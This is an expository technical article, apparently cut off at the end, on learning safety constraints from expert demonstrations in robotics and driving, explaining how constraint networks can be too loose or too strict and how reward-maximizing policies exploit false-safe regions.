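# How policies exploit errors in safety constraints learned from demonstrations

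## Learning a safety constraint from demonstrations

A robot or a self-driving car can learn a safety rule from recordings of an expert who obeys it. A neural network infers the rule from the recordings. A policy, which chooses the system's actions, then collects as much reward as it can while avoiding states the network rates as forbidden. These ratings are reliable only for situations close to those in the training data. Elsewhere, the network may rate a dangerous state as allowed, and the policy will tend to pass through that state if doing so earns more reward.

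Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, report results that look like a planner exploiting errors in a learned constraint. They tested a route planner in simulated mazes, using obstacle maps that several methods had learned from recorded behavior. In one maze, with a map learned by an existing method called ICSDICE, the planner earned an average total reward of −45.8 and spent 17.4% of its time steps in forbidden space. With the true map, it earned a lower reward, −58.2, and spent 1.8% of its steps there. It still entered forbidden space because the controller that followed the route sometimes clipped a corner. The planner with the ICSDICE map probably took shortcuts through obstacles missing from that map, but this is an inference, because the study compared learning methods and did not try to isolate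 a cause.

In such a system, a neural network called the *constraint network* scores how permissible a state or state-action pair is. A *false-safe region* is a set of states or state-action pairs that get a good score but violate the real rule. *Constraint exploitation* occurs when a policy gains reward by entering a false-safe region.

Interest in learned constraints comes mainly from driving and robotics. *DRIVE* (2025) uses them to guide autonomous vehicles' trajectories, and *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) extracts them from visual recordings for a robot's motion planner. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) turns demonstrations into functions that a controller uses to keep a system inside a safe set. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse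 reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to separate the constraint that experts share from their individual preferences. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) add healthcare and sports analytics as possible applications, but note that most of the field's test beds are simulations.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward J(π), usually with a discount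 factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) for each step and a budget α, the most total cost that a policy may incur. The task becomes:

maximize J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ α

The framework goes back to Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays, low losses and high throughput. If the budget is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the policy may sometimes incur costs as long as their expected total stays within the budget. If the budget is zero, the constraint is hard, and the policy may never enter a state that carries a cost.

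All of this assumes that somebody can write down the cost function. That is easy for a speed limit. But human drivers also keep a distance that depends on traffic, weather and local habit, and few of them could state it as a formula. The learner then never observes the *true cost*, the cost under the real constraint, and has to infer it.

### What a detour reveals

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) explains the inference with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent gets more reward the faster it arrives. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator in which the learner trains has no lion, so a learner that only maximizes reward takes the lower bridge and would be eaten in the real world. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. Because the expert accepts less reward by arriving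 later, a learner can conclude that something forbids the lower bridge, even if it never finds out what.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related method, would explain the detour by inferring a different reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead keeps the simple reward and infers a missing constraint. It usually takes the reward as known because, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same demonstrations.

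Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the reasoning into a calculation. They assume an expert who is good but imperfect. Among the trajectories that the constraints allow, each one occurs with a probability proportional to exp(β r(τ)), where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and β measures how closely the expert pursues reward. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero. This is the maximum-entropy model of behavior. If a candidate constraint set C allows all the demonstrations τᵢ, their likelihood is:

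p(demonstrations | C) = ∏ᵢ exp(β r(τᵢ)) / Z(C)

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over every trajectory that C allows. The numerators do not depend on C, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes Z(C) smallest without forbidding anything the expert did. In practice, it forbids the high-reward trajectories that the expert did not take. Suppose the two bridges are the only routes, with β r(τ) equal to 3 for the lower and 2 for the upper. An unconstrained expert would take the upper bridge 27% of the time, so ten upper-bridge trips in a row would have a probability of about two in a million, compared with 1 if the lower bridge were forbidden.

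An unrestricted search for constraints can trivially forbid everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy procedure that starts with no constraints and adds one forbidden state, action or feature at a time. Each addition is the one that rules out the largest share of the behavior still expected under the current constraints. They stop when another addition would barely bring the predicted behavior closer to the demonstrations. On recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, with the floor divided into one-foot squares, the procedure found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

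### Fitting the constraint network

A list of forbidden squares works for a small grid whose transitions are known in advance, but not for a simulated walking robot like Ant, whose state consists of 113 continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a) that scores each action in a given state between 0 and 1, high if it is permissible and low if it is forbidden. The feasibility ζ(τ) of a trajectory is the product of its steps' scores, so a single score near 0 brings the feasibility of the whole trajectory close to 0. A step's *estimated cost* is one minus its score, so a step in a false-safe region, with a score near 1, has an estimated cost near 0.

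Putting ζ(τ) into the likelihood in place of the yes-or-no rule, and differentiating the logarithm with respect to the network's weights, gives the training rule:

gradient = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ log ζ(τᵢ) − E[ ∇ log ζ(τ) ], with τ drawn from the current policy

The sum is over the N expert demonstrations. The expectation, which comes from differentiating log Z, is over the trajectories of a policy that pursues reward under the network's current constraint. Following this gradient raises the scores along the expert's trajectories and lowers them along the policy's. If the expert and the policy visit the same states equally often, the two effects cancel. In the cartoon, the first policy crosses the lower bridge and the expert never does, so the lower bridge's score falls. Anwar and colleagues also add a sparsity regularizer, which penalizes the network for forbidding more than necessary.

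Both this method and its tabular predecessor rest on a likelihood that is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

### Training a policy against the network

The gradient needs trajectories from a policy that maximizes reward under the current estimated cost, and finding that policy is a constrained problem in its own right. Anwar and colleagues want a hard constraint, but they cannot set the budget to exactly zero. The network's scores never quite reach 1, so every trajectory carries some estimated cost and no policy would qualify. They choose a very small α instead and solve:

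min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π) + (1/β) H(π) − λ ( E[1 − ζ(τ)] − α )

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, which keeps the policy in line with the maximum-entropy model. The Lagrange multiplier λ weights the estimated cost. The scheme comes from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor. The policy changes quickly to increase the expression, while λ adjusts slowly. λ rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls once the cost drops below it, which lets the policy concentrate on reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) still raises and lowers λ this way. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the cost in this rule is always the estimated one. A policy that spends its time in a false-safe region therefore stays within the budget according to the estimate, and the λ term does not push it to leave.

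The full algorithm trains a policy against the current network, uses the policy's trajectories to update the network, and repeats. Retraining the policy after every small change to the network would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues keep one policy for several network updates. They correct for the mismatch between the policy and the updated network by weighting each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. They stop updating the network when the policy it implies has drifted too far from the one in use.

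The survey by Liu and colleagues includes an example on a grid. At first there is no constraint, and the policy heads straight for the goal. The expert never took that path, so the learner marks part of it as forbidden. The next policy finds another path, the learner blocks that one too, and this repeats until the policy reproduces the expert's route.

This back-and-forth can repair false-safe regions. When a policy enters one during training, its trajectory becomes training data, and the next update tends to raise the estimated cost there. A *frozen constraint* is a network that no longer changes while a policy optimizes against it, so its false-safe regions remain even after the policy enters them.

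### Where the network has data

*Demonstration support* is the set of states and actions that the expert visits with non-negligible probability. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) come close to equating it with safety in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe a safe action as one within the support of the expert demonstrations.

The training data extend beyond the support of the demonstrations because they include rollouts (trial trajectories) of the policies that the algorithm trained along the way. If rollouts reach a state that the expert never visits, the network learns from those examples to assign the state a high cost, even though the expert's absence is the only evidence that it is dangerous.

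No term of the gradient refers to states that neither the expert nor any rollout has reached, so their scores depend on weights the network fitted to other states. In their survey, Liu and colleagues locate the problem of epistemic uncertainty here, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and that more data could remove. Whether the network will underrate a state's cost therefore depends much more on whether training ever reached that state than on whether the demonstrations include it.

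Online methods visit more states by running partly trained policies, which may violate the constraint during training, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Offline methods are limited to the states in a fixed dataset.

### Measuring safety and reward

Scoring a learned constraint requires knowing the true one, which nobody knows for real drivers. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues therefore adds artificial constraints to simulated environments and trains expert agents under them. The learner receives only the experts' behavior. One simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, may not move back past a fixed line, although moving backward is easier for it and distance earns reward. In a highway simulation built from recordings of German traffic, the car must stay below 40 meters per second or, in another version, at least 20 meters from other vehicles. The limits were chosen so that an agent trained without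 them tends to break them for the extra reward.

Researchers usually report a *violation rate*, but they define it differently. Anwar and colleagues count violations per time step, as do Jang and colleagues in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023). The benchmark by Liu and colleagues measures the share of trajectories that contain a violation. A policy that violates the constraint for one step in every 1,000-step trajectory has a violation rate of 0.1% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

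An agent can easily get a low violation rate by doing very little, so papers also report the reward it earns before any violation. Anwar and colleagues measure this reward in an environment that ends the episode as soon as the agent breaks the constraint. On the benchmark's highway speed task, one baseline had the lowest violation rate, breaking the constraint in 14% of trajectories, but its average reward before violation was −19.3. A baseline built on the maximum-entropy method broke the constraint in 31% of trajectories and earned 0.97.

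Reward before violation, though, leaves out whatever the policy gained by breaking the constraint, so a policy that exploits the constraint can score the same as one that breaks it through clumsiness. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare the full reward, including any earned after a violation, with the *best safe return*, the highest reward that any policy can earn while obeying the true constraint. A policy whose average reward exceeds the best safe return must be breaking the constraint and gaining reward by doing so. In the maze experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the reward of the planner with the true map approximates the best safe return, which makes their result more informative than a violation rate alone would be.

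## What safe demonstrations settle and what they leave open

Safe demonstrations divide a system's states into three groups. The states the expert visited are safe, assuming the expert never violates the safety constraint. Some unvisited states must be unsafe, because the expert's behavior would make no sense otherwise. All other states are undetermined, because the expert would have behaved the same way whether they were safe or not.

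*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a procedure that can label a state "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The procedure first assumes that the state is unsafe and searches for a constraint that fits the demonstrations. If there is none, the state must be safe. It then assumes that the state is safe and searches again, and if no constraint fits, the state must be unsafe. If both searches find a constraint, the answer is "unsure". A constraint network scores every state and has no "unsure" answer. It can give a score of 0.9 to a state the expert visited a hundred times and the same score to a state the expert never visited.

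### Three cells in a corridor

Suppose a robot has to get from a start to a goal and loses one point of reward for every move. A corridor of three cells, A, B and C, connects the two, and passing through it takes four moves. The only other route takes six, and the expert always takes it. All three cells are unsafe, but the learner does not know this.

If the corridor were safe, the expert could have taken a route two moves shorter, so at least one of its three cells, A, B and C, must be unsafe. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the cells as safe or unsafe, and the demonstration rules out only the one in which all three are safe. Each cell is safe in some of the remaining seven and unsafe in others, so the learner can't tell which cells are unsafe. To prove that a particular cell is unsafe, the learner needs a better route through that cell that the expert didn't take, with every other cell on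 it already known to be safe.

A learner biased toward small constraints will get this example wrong. The greedy procedure of Scobee and Sastry would forbid one cell and stop, because that already closes the corridor. The other two cells would then be a false-safe region, wrongly counted as safe. This does no harm as long as every route through the corridor crosses the forbidden cell. But if someone later opens a side door further along, a reward-maximizing policy may use it to cross the other two cells.

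### The premises behind the inference

Chou, Berenson and Ozay had worked out the general form of this argument two years earlier, in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). Their learner is given the reward and the dynamics (how the system responds to each control input), so it can calculate which alternatives would have been better than the demonstration and which of those were physically possible. They also assume that the expert is near-optimal and would not have passed up an alternative that was clearly better, possible and allowed. Every clearly better and possible alternative must therefore break the unknown rule somewhere.

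Their algorithm collects such alternatives by random sampling. It starts from one better trajectory, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it better and possible, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a labeling, with 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, that satisfies two kinds of condition:

- for each demonstration, the labels of the cells it crosses add up to 0
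- for each declined alternative, the labels of the cells it crosses add up to at least 1

A cell is provably unsafe if no labeling satisfies all the conditions once that cell is set to 0.

Long alternatives contribute little because one that crosses k undetermined cells rules out only the labelings in which all k are safe, or one in 2ᵏ. An alternative that departs from the demonstration in a single undetermined cell rules out half of the labelings. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample short detours from a demonstration while holding the rest of it fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the argument for such short stretches. If an expert would have done better by deviating for H steps and then continuing as well as the true constraint allows, at least one of those H steps must break the constraint. Otherwise the deviation and its continuation would form a safe trajectory better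 than the expert's, which is assumed to be the best safe one. Their learning method uses a learned model of the dynamics to generate such deviations.

A small experiment by Chou and colleagues illustrates how much the declined alternatives add. On a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible constraints. Four demonstrations of shortest safe paths cut this to 256 when the learner used only the cells that the expert had visited. Adding the shorter paths that the expert had declined left three. The remaining constraints differed only in which of two cells were unsafe. At least one had to be, as with the three cells in the corridor problem, and no other task on that grid could have distinguished the remaining constraints.

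### Only the edge of an unsafe region is provable

Chou and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, demonstrations cannot map the whole unsafe region, however many there are. If the system moves at most a distance Δx per time step, every provably unsafe state lies within Δx of the region's edge. As in the corridor, a state is provably unsafe only if all the other states on some declined trajectory are known to be safe, including the ones just before and just after it. The state must therefore be one step away from a safe state. When time is continuous and the steps shrink to zero, only states on the boundary can be proved unsafe.

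In the corridor, a new task might place a bonus in A and let the robot return to the start. If the expert left the bonus there, that would prove that A is unsafe. A bonus left in C, which the robot can reach from the other end, would prove that C is unsafe. But the robot can reach B only through A or C, so if both are unsafe, no task can prove that B is unsafe too. In this sense, a large unsafe region is harder to learn than a small one. If B were the only unsafe cell, the expert could collect the bonuses in A and C, and the expert's refusal to cross the corridor would then show that B is unsafe.

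Safe demonstrations may leave even part of an obstacle's edge undetermined. If the expert minimizes path length, dipping into an obstacle along one of its long straight sides doesn't shorten the path, so those sides remain undetermined. Chou and colleagues also show that the part of an obstacle that can be proved unsafe can become small when the dynamics leave the system few alternative ways to get from one point to another.

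Knowing the shape of the constraint helps a great deal. If the learner knows that the unsafe region is a solid box, proving that A and C are unsafe also proves that B is. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, proves that the learner can identify at most the unsafe states that the outer shell implies, given the assumed form of the constraint. In one of the 2018 experiments, the learner knew that only the steepness of the terrain mattered, and it needed only one demonstration to find the exact slope at which a robot would slip.

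A constraint network starts without a known shape for the unsafe region. Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar scores, so the network may well mark B as unsafe after learning that A and C are. But that would be a guess about the region's interior, and the expert's behavior provides no way to check it.

### When a premise fails

What the learner can infer from the demonstration depends on knowing the reward. Suppose the longer route passes a charging point worth three extra points, and the learner does not know this. The expert's detour then earns more than the corridor would, so all three cells could be safe, which is the eighth labeling that the demonstration seemed to rule out. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* lists a fully known reward and a single type of expert among the restrictive assumptions of earlier work.

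A learner can search for the reward and the constraint together, as Chou and colleagues do in their 2020 paper. But each additional reward that might explain the behavior can add constraints that fit the demonstrations and can't rule any out, so the number of states on which all the fitting constraints agree can't increase.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network's estimate, the resulting policies broke the constraint more often on all five of their simulated robots. Violations rose from 54 to 134 time steps per 1,000-step episode for Half-Cheetah, and from 15 to 89 for an ant-like robot with limits on how fast its joints could turn. Their method uses the slope of the reward as well as its value, so a network that predicts rewards accurately can still be a poor basis for inferring a constraint. When they also trained the network to match the slope, the increase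 disappeared on two of the five robots and shrank on the others.

If the robot is too wide for the corridor, the fact that the expert avoids it is not evidence that the corridor is unsafe. A learner whose dynamics model wrongly allows the robot to fit would conclude that something in the corridor is forbidden.

Another problem remains even when the model is right. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish states in which a failure has already happened from those in which it can no longer be prevented. A car that has hit a tree is in the first group, and a car about to hit one with no room to brake is in the second. A competent expert avoids both, and the paper proves that the best policies are the same whether the rule forbids only the first group or both. A learner therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which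 of the two rules applies.

The states from which a collision is unavoidable depend on the vehicle. In a test with two simulated cars and one circular obstacle, the constraint learned for each car resembled its set of such states. That set was larger for the car that steered and changed speed less well. A constraint learned from this car would keep a more agile one away from places where it could drive safely.

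If the expert sometimes takes routes up to 50% longer than necessary, a six-move demonstration is no evidence that a four-move route is forbidden. In general, when the cost of the expert's path may be up to 1 + δ times that of the best safe path, Chou and colleagues count an alternative as certainly forbidden only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. Fewer alternatives meet this condition as δ grows.

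They tried a softer rule on demonstrations from people steering a car in a driving simulator. The rule treated a path as certainly unsafe if its objective value was more than 10% lower than that of the human's path. For smaller differences, the assumed probability that the path was unsafe fell gradually to zero. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because this rule can mislabel paths.

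Human experts may also settle for a route that is better than all similar ones without considering a completely different one. The 2020 method by Chou and colleagues allows for this by requiring only that no small change would have improved the demonstration. It therefore doesn't treat an expert's not taking a very different route as evidence that the route is unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of condition to locate an invisible wall at position −3, given a single demonstration and the knowledge that the constraint was a wall. They estimated its position as −2.98 for Half-Cheetah and −2.05 for the ant-like robot, whose demonstration fitted the optimality condition less well.

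### Costs that fit equally well

Two constraints that differ only in unvisited states can fit the data equally well. The likelihood Scobee and Sastry use depends on a constraint only through the set of trajectories it allows. Forbidding A alone and forbidding all three cells both close the corridor and leave the same trajectories, so they have exactly the same likelihood.

The same happens with a constraint network, because different scores can have the same product. A feasibility of 0.01 for the corridor can come from scores of 0.01, 1 and 1, or from three scores of about 0.22. In practice, training lowers the scores of all three cells while the policy still uses the corridor, so the network may forbid all of them. But if it forbids only one, the demonstrations contain nothing that would correct it.

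Other differences do change the likelihood, but by too little to matter. Suppose a third route takes 30 moves and passes through an unvisited cell. With β = 1, it is e⁻²⁴ times as likely as the six-move route. Forbidding that cell would make the demonstration more likely by only about one part in 26 billion, because a good expert would almost never go there even if the cell were safe.

When several constraints fit the demonstrations, the usual approach is to prefer the smallest. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), this approach aims more to reproduce the expert's behavior than to find the constraints behind it.

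Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of solutions instead of choosing one. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and keep the feasible costs that penalize as few state-action pairs as possible. For each pair, they compare the expected future cost of taking the action, and then following the expert, with the expected future cost of following the expert from the start. They do the same for reward. This gives three cases:

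- If the expert takes the action, its expected cost equals the expert's.
- If the expert never takes the action although it would earn more reward, its expected cost is higher than the expert's.
- If the expert never takes the action and it would not earn more, its expected cost is no higher than the expert's.

With a hard constraint, an action in the second case can have any positive cost, so the demonstrations show that the action is forbidden but not how bad it is.

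The demonstrations do not require the third case, which follows from the decision to penalize as little as possible. A cost function that also penalized these actions would explain the expert's behavior just as well. Under a hard constraint, the rule gives them zero cost, even if some are dangerous. In two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues tested, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one. It missed forbidden cells that the expert could avoid without losing reward, and these would become false-safe regions as soon as a different task made them attractive. A more cautious approach is to treat all unseen behavior as unsafe, as David Lindner and colleagues (2023) do by limiting the policy to mixtures of the demonstrated behavior.

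Even this minimal set is hard to estimate. Yue and colleagues assume that the learner can observe the expert's choice in every state it explores, which is more than a recording provides. They bound the error in the learned cost by the errors in the learner's models of the dynamics and the expert. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried an action in a state. For an action it has never tried in a state, the bound is no better than the largest possible cost. The bound is also looser when a forbidden action would have earned the expert little extra reward, because small errors can then hide the gain.

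### How many experts would settle it

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give a condition under which the true cost would be the only solution, apart from its scale. Let ρ(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's expected total cost is then

Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

Suppose several experts pursue different tasks under the same constraint, and each uses up the budget exactly. Their total costs are then equal, so for any two of them

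Σ (ρ₁(s, a) − ρ₂(s, a)) c(s, a) = 0.

This is one linear equation with an unknown cost for each state-action pair. Only the relative sizes of the costs matter, so the learner needs one fewer equation than there are unknowns. Each equation compares two experts, so the learner needs as many experts as there are state-action pairs. A 10×10 grid with four actions requires 400 experts, and a robot with continuous states requires infinitely many.

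Each expert must also be optimal for its task and able to get more reward if the constraint were lifted. No expert's visit frequencies may be a mixture of the others'. The frequencies must also lie in the interior of the set of possible ones, which means that each expert takes every possible action at least occasionally. Kim and colleagues allow negative costs, so an expert can offset a violation with negative costs elsewhere. If costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero, no safe expert can meet this last requirement, because it would have to enter forbidden states. Since safe experts never visit those states, the costs there drop out of the equations, and adding more experts does not help.

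The authors consider full identification "too strong a goal". It requires knowing the cost everywhere, while a policy only has to be safe in the places where its reward leads it. For a single task, they prove that their training procedure finds a constraint under which the policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. Training on enough tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution gives a similar guarantee, on average, for new tasks from that distribution. When they added random noise to the actions of their simulated experts, the learned constraints were somewhat inaccurate, but the policies were as safe as the experts and earned more reward.

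This is a good answer for the original corridor task, where forbidding A alone is enough to send the robot the long way around. But it requires knowing where the policy will go, which depends partly on the learned constraint. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the policy after each update of the constraint. If the constraint is frozen, a new reward or side door can lead the policy into states whose safety the demonstrations never settled.

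## When a constraint network is too loose and when it is too strict

When the demonstrations don't show whether a state is safe, the constraint network's score for that state depends on the training objective, any prior the designer builds in, and how the network extrapolates. Experiments have found that the network can be either too permissive or too strict in such states.

For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues drew four constraint maps on a 7×7 grid and tested how well four methods could recover them. In most cases the recovered map forbade more cells than the true one, although most methods learned policies that matched the expert's well. On the benchmark's simulated robots, policies trained with the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues never broke the true constraint with the ant-like robot, but broke it in 88% of trajectories with a swimming robot. A learned constraint that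 was too loose could explain those violations, but so could poor policy training.

### The push toward "feasible"

Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity regularizer to the likelihood that their network maximizes:

R = −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|, summed over the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Any trajectory with a feasibility ζ(τ) below 1 lowers the objective, so the regularizer pushes feasibility up. It is meant to keep the network from overfitting a small dataset and to find the fewest constraints that explain the expert's behavior.

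For a trajectory that only the policy takes, the likelihood contributes −∇ log ζ(τ) to the gradient, and the regularizer contributes +δ ζ(τ) ∇ log ζ(τ). If training averages both terms over the same trajectories, the second is always smaller, because δ and ζ(τ) are both below 1. The regularizer can then slow the fall in the score but not reverse it, and it has almost no effect once ζ(τ) is close to 0. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that regularization had little effect on the size of the recovered constraints.

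Like the rest of the training objective, the regularizer acts directly only on states that some trajectory reaches.

### Forgetting what was forbidden

The network's examples of forbidden states come from rollouts of the current policy or a recent one. A policy trained to avoid a state soon stops visiting it, so the network gets no more examples of that state labeled as forbidden.

In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) describe "constraint forgetting", in which a neural network starts treating a forbidden area as feasible again after the policy has left it. This can happen through noise, because each update changes weights that affect many states. The greedy procedure of Scobee and Sastry avoids the problem because it never removes a state from its list of forbidden ones.

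In one experiment, the maximum-entropy method trained a constraint network for a simulated robot that had to steer around an irregular obstacle. By iteration 18, the network had marked most of the obstacle as forbidden. By iteration 26, the policy's path had come close to the demonstrations, so training was raising and lowering the scores of nearly the same states, and the network lost part of what it had learned. By iteration 30, the policy had shifted toward the obstacle and was breaking the true constraint.

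Alternating between training the policy and training the network can therefore create regions that the network wrongly classifies as safe, as well as remove them. In this run, more training could still have corrected the error, because the policy was again producing rollouts in the forgotten area. Freezing the network at iteration 26 would have left the error in place.

To fix this, Peng and Billard use a memory buffer. After each iteration, they store the sampled states that the network classifies as forbidden with the highest confidence and reuse them as examples in all later iterations. Without the buffer, the accuracy of the learned map in the obstacle task was still oscillating after two million time steps.

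### Confident scores far from the data

In regions that no rollout has visited, a constraint network's scores are extrapolations. The networks in Peng and Billard's experiments have leaky ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero, and a final sigmoid that squeezes the output to between 0 and 1. Such a network is piecewise linear before the sigmoid. Far enough out in any direction, the value entering the sigmoid usually rises or falls at a constant rate, so the score approaches 1 or 0 and the network is most confident where it has no evidence.

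In Half-Cheetah, which has a wall at −3, a network that has learned to lower its score to the left of the wall will probably also forbid position −100, which is correct. To the right, the score probably stays close to 1. If there were a second wall so far to the right that neither the expert nor any rollout reached it, the states behind it would be a false-safe region. If the ground became safe again somewhere to the left of the first wall, the network would wrongly forbid that area.

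### The pull toward forbidding everything else

Kim and colleagues describe the opposite effect, which makes constraints too strict. Many methods reward the policy for some randomness, as the maximum-entropy model does. If the policy class is rich enough, such a policy visits every reachable state with nonzero probability, while the expert visits only some of them. Lowering the score of any state the expert does not visit therefore helps separate the policy from the expert, so training favors forbidding everything the expert did not do.

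Without a regularizer or a prior, the constraint that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations forbids every reachable state outside them. Training does not get that far because it uses a limited number of sampled rollouts, which will almost certainly miss a state that the policy reaches once in a billion trajectories. Training therefore pushes the network strongly to forbid states that the policies visited often and the expert avoided, but does not push it to forbid states that no rollout reached. A single network can be too strict about the first group and too loose about the second.

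Kim and colleagues trained a constraint network that was too strict on demonstrations of a single task in a simulated maze. They divided the maze into a 10×10 grid to compare the learned walls with the real ones, which fill 36 cells. The network marked all 36 as forbidden, along with 15 open cells. These included seven of the ten cells in the rightmost column, where the goals of the ten tasks lay.

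Combining ten networks, each trained on a different task, did not help. Averaging them forbade 52 cells, and forbidding any cell that at least one network ruled out forbade 69. Each network had treated its own expert's absence from a cell as evidence that the cell was forbidden, even if another expert had walked through it safely. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered the walls correctly.

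Liu and colleagues saw this tendency again when they added random noise to their robots' movements. A moderate amount of noise lowered the violation rate of some methods, and they attribute the drop to stricter constraints. Noise may make the constraints stricter by spreading the rollouts over more states that the expert never visited.

### Treating rollouts as unlabeled

Some of this strictness comes from labeling every rollout state as unsafe. If a policy cuts through an obstacle, most of its path may still be safe. Peng and Billard therefore use positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier when only some of the positive examples have labels. They treat demonstrated states as safe and leave rollout states unlabeled, since each may be safe or unsafe.

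Peng and Billard first train an ordinary classifier to tell demonstrated states from rollout states. They assume that the demonstrations supply the same fraction f of the examples at every safe state, so the classifier's output equals f times the probability that the state is safe. A state is then more likely safe than not if the output exceeds 0.5f, so they use that as the threshold instead of 0.5.

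The threshold is 0.2 in two of the three tasks. If both datasets have equal weight, the network then forbids a state only when rollouts visit it at least four times as often as demonstrations do. With a threshold of 0.5, it would forbid any state that rollouts visit at least as often as demonstrations do, which can include much of the expert's own route.

They also keep only rollouts that earn more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point, with some margin in two of the tasks. A rollout that earns less is no reason to suspect a violation, and without this filter, rollouts from a badly trained policy can teach the network to forbid safe places.

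The lower threshold also explained an earlier result, in which Anwar and colleagues found that a plain classifier earned much less reward than their maximum-entropy method on Half-Cheetah. Peng and Billard reran the code and found that the two learned constraints were about equally accurate. But the classifier gave a score of about 0.5 to states that the policy and the expert visited equally often, so even the expert's route had an estimated cost. With a budget of zero, the multiplier λ kept growing and suppressed the reward. When Peng and Billard counted a cost only for scores below 0.2, the reward rose to the level of the maximum-entropy method.

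A lower threshold does not help with a safe state that the expert never visited. If rollouts go there, its score falls toward 0 and the network forbids it. The assumption about f rules this case out, but Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, concede that it may be unrealistic and replace it with a rule based on distance. For each rollout state, they calculate the average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states:

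S(s) = (1/k) Σ distance(s, s′), summed over the k nearest demonstrated states s′

Only states with S(s) above a threshold d are used as examples of forbidden states. Most states closer than that are not used as examples of either forbidden or allowed states, so the network has to interpolate.

The threshold d thus sets how strict the constraint is. At zero, the method treats nearly every undemonstrated state that a rollout reaches as forbidden, while a large value allows more of them. The demonstrations cannot determine the right value, and Peng and Billard describe d as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. For Half-Cheetah, they set d by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden.

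In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of what it ruled out was actually forbidden, so it was about twice as large as necessary. The policy broke the true constraint in 0.5% of time steps. With a second way of controlling the arm, the learned constraint was even stricter and covered 99.9% of the forbidden space. The policy then broke the true constraint in 0.15% of time steps.

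When the task was to infer how fast a user wanted the arm to move, the distance-based method broke the speed limits in 3.5% of time steps, compared with 28% for the maximum-entropy method. The learned constraints differed much less in their overlap with the true constraint, which was 0.87 for the distance-based method and 0.77 for the maximum-entropy method. Overlap is the number of points that both the learned and true constraints forbid, divided by the number that at least one forbids. It does not distinguish between a constraint that is too strict and one that is too loose.

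### What a prior decides

Bayesian methods make the default explicit in a prior, which gives the probability of each constraint before the learner has seen any data. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) update the prior with the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

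The corridor example shows how much can depend on the prior. Suppose each of the cells A, B and C is unsafe with prior probability p, independently of the others. The expert's detour rules out only the case in which all three are safe, so the probability that any given cell is unsafe becomes

p / (1 − (1 − p)³).

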